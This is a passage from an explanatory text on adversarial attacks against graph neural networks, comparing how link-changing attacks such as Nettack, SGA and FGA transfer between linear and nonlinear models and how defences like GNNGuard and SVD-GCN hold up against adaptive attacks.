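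Ngo and colleagues' benchmark allows a rough comparison of linear and nonlinear sources. Its SGA attack uses SGC, a graph network without the nonlinear step, while its FGA attack uses a GCN. A naive attack uses no source and either adds a link to a node with many links or removes a link to a neighbour with influential features, chosen partly at random. For Cora nodes that the target originally classified correctly, the table shows the percentage misclassified after two link changes, without retraining. GIN, GraphSAGE and PNA are graph networks that combine information from neighbours in other ways.

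| Target | Naive attack | FGA (GCN source) | SGA (linear source) | Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 22.5 | 46.1 | 44.7 | 49.6 |
| GIN | 37.1 | 31.1 | 34.7 | 45.2 |
| GraphSAGE | 34.0 | 31.1 | 33.5 | 41.9 |
| PNA | 41.6 | 40.4 | 40.3 | 49.9 |

The attack computed on the linear source did about as well as the one computed on the GCN, though the two also search differently. Neither did better than the naive attack on the last three targets. Nettack was the most successful of the four attacks on every target. Ngo and colleagues list its source only as a GCN, but *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a linearised GCN.

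On a citation graph of 169,343 papers, SGA was the best of the three attacks that finished within the time limit. With five changes, SGA fooled GraphSAGE on 71% of the attacked nodes, compared with 28% for an attack computed on a GCN. Some of this advantage may come from SGA's search, which covers only a small part of the graph around each node.

Nettack's one-change attacks fooled a GCN on only 2% to 3% of nodes in two graphs of Wikipedia pages, where linked pages often have different labels. SGA also uses a linear source model but succeeded on 45% to 52%, so the linear source alone does not explain Nettack's failure.

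The number of changes allowed also matters. Zügner and colleagues found that 95% of nodes with over 100 links were misclassified under attack, but they allowed more changes for nodes with more links. Ngo and colleagues allowed at most five changes, and their attacks on the best-connected nodes succeeded only 5% to 28% of the time.

### Linear graph models as targets

Like the malware experiments with a strongly regularised linear SVM, Nettack shows that a linear model can be an excellent source for attacks on a network. It does not show that the linear model is easier to fool, because Zügner and colleagues computed no white-box attack on the full GCN to compare with the one on its linearised version. If an attack computed on the GCN needed fewer changes than the one on the linearised version, the GCN would be the weaker model.

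*Turning Strengths into Weaknesses* (2023) tested transfer in the other direction, from a GCN to the linear SGC. Under four attacks on Cora with a budget of 15, accuracy fell to 63–73% on the GCN and 66–76% on SGC.

SGC did slightly better against every attack, but that is expected when the changes are designed for the other model. *Attack by Unlearning* (2026) also used a GCN as the source model for its attack, which takes effect when a model has to forget part of its training data. SGC was about as vulnerable as the GCN, while a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, was more vulnerable than either.

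### Defended networks and stronger attacks

Defences can block much of this transfer. GNNGuard, for example, gives little weight to links between nodes with dissimilar features, the kind that attacks such as Nettack tend to add. In Ngo and colleagues' tests on Cora, one change by Nettack fooled an ordinary GCN on 30% of nodes but GNNGuard on 7%. For SGA, the figures were 26% and 8%.

Mujkanovic and colleagues showed that such results can be misleading. They tested seven defences, first with changes computed on an undefended GCN, in some cases a linearised one, and then with attacks designed for each defence. The designed attacks lowered their measure of robustness, which combines accuracy across many budgets, by 40% on average. Under these attacks, almost half of the defended networks did worse than an undefended GCN.

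One of these defences, SVD-GCN, replaces the table of links with a simplified approximation that filters out most of Nettack's changes. Mujkanovic and colleagues found changes that survive this filter, often involving links to nodes that already had many links. Changing 2% of the links in Cora-ML reduced the network's accuracy to below 24%. Removing links was particularly effective against GNNGuard, because that defence ignores suspicious links but cannot restore missing ones.

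Changes computed on one defended network were often effective against another, although the attack designed for a given network was the strongest in 15 of 16 cases. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore recommend trying a collection of such changes on any new defence, as a minimum test before designing an attack for it.

Ngo and colleagues found that computing one of their attacks directly on the defended networks, instead of on a GCN, made only a marginal difference. This may be because they used the same general method for every network rather than designing attacks to get around each defence. In an extreme example of misleading robustness, no attack in their benchmark ever fooled GNNGuard on one of the Wikipedia graphs, because GNNGuard had removed every link before making its predictions.

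Newer architectures can also need new attacks. Graph transformers let each node use information from all the others, and some of their components have no usable gradient with respect to the links. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) replaced these components with smooth approximations to attack five graph transformers directly. In some tests, adding nodes that changed 2% of the links halved a model's accuracy. Adversarial training with the same attacks made the transformers substantially more robust.
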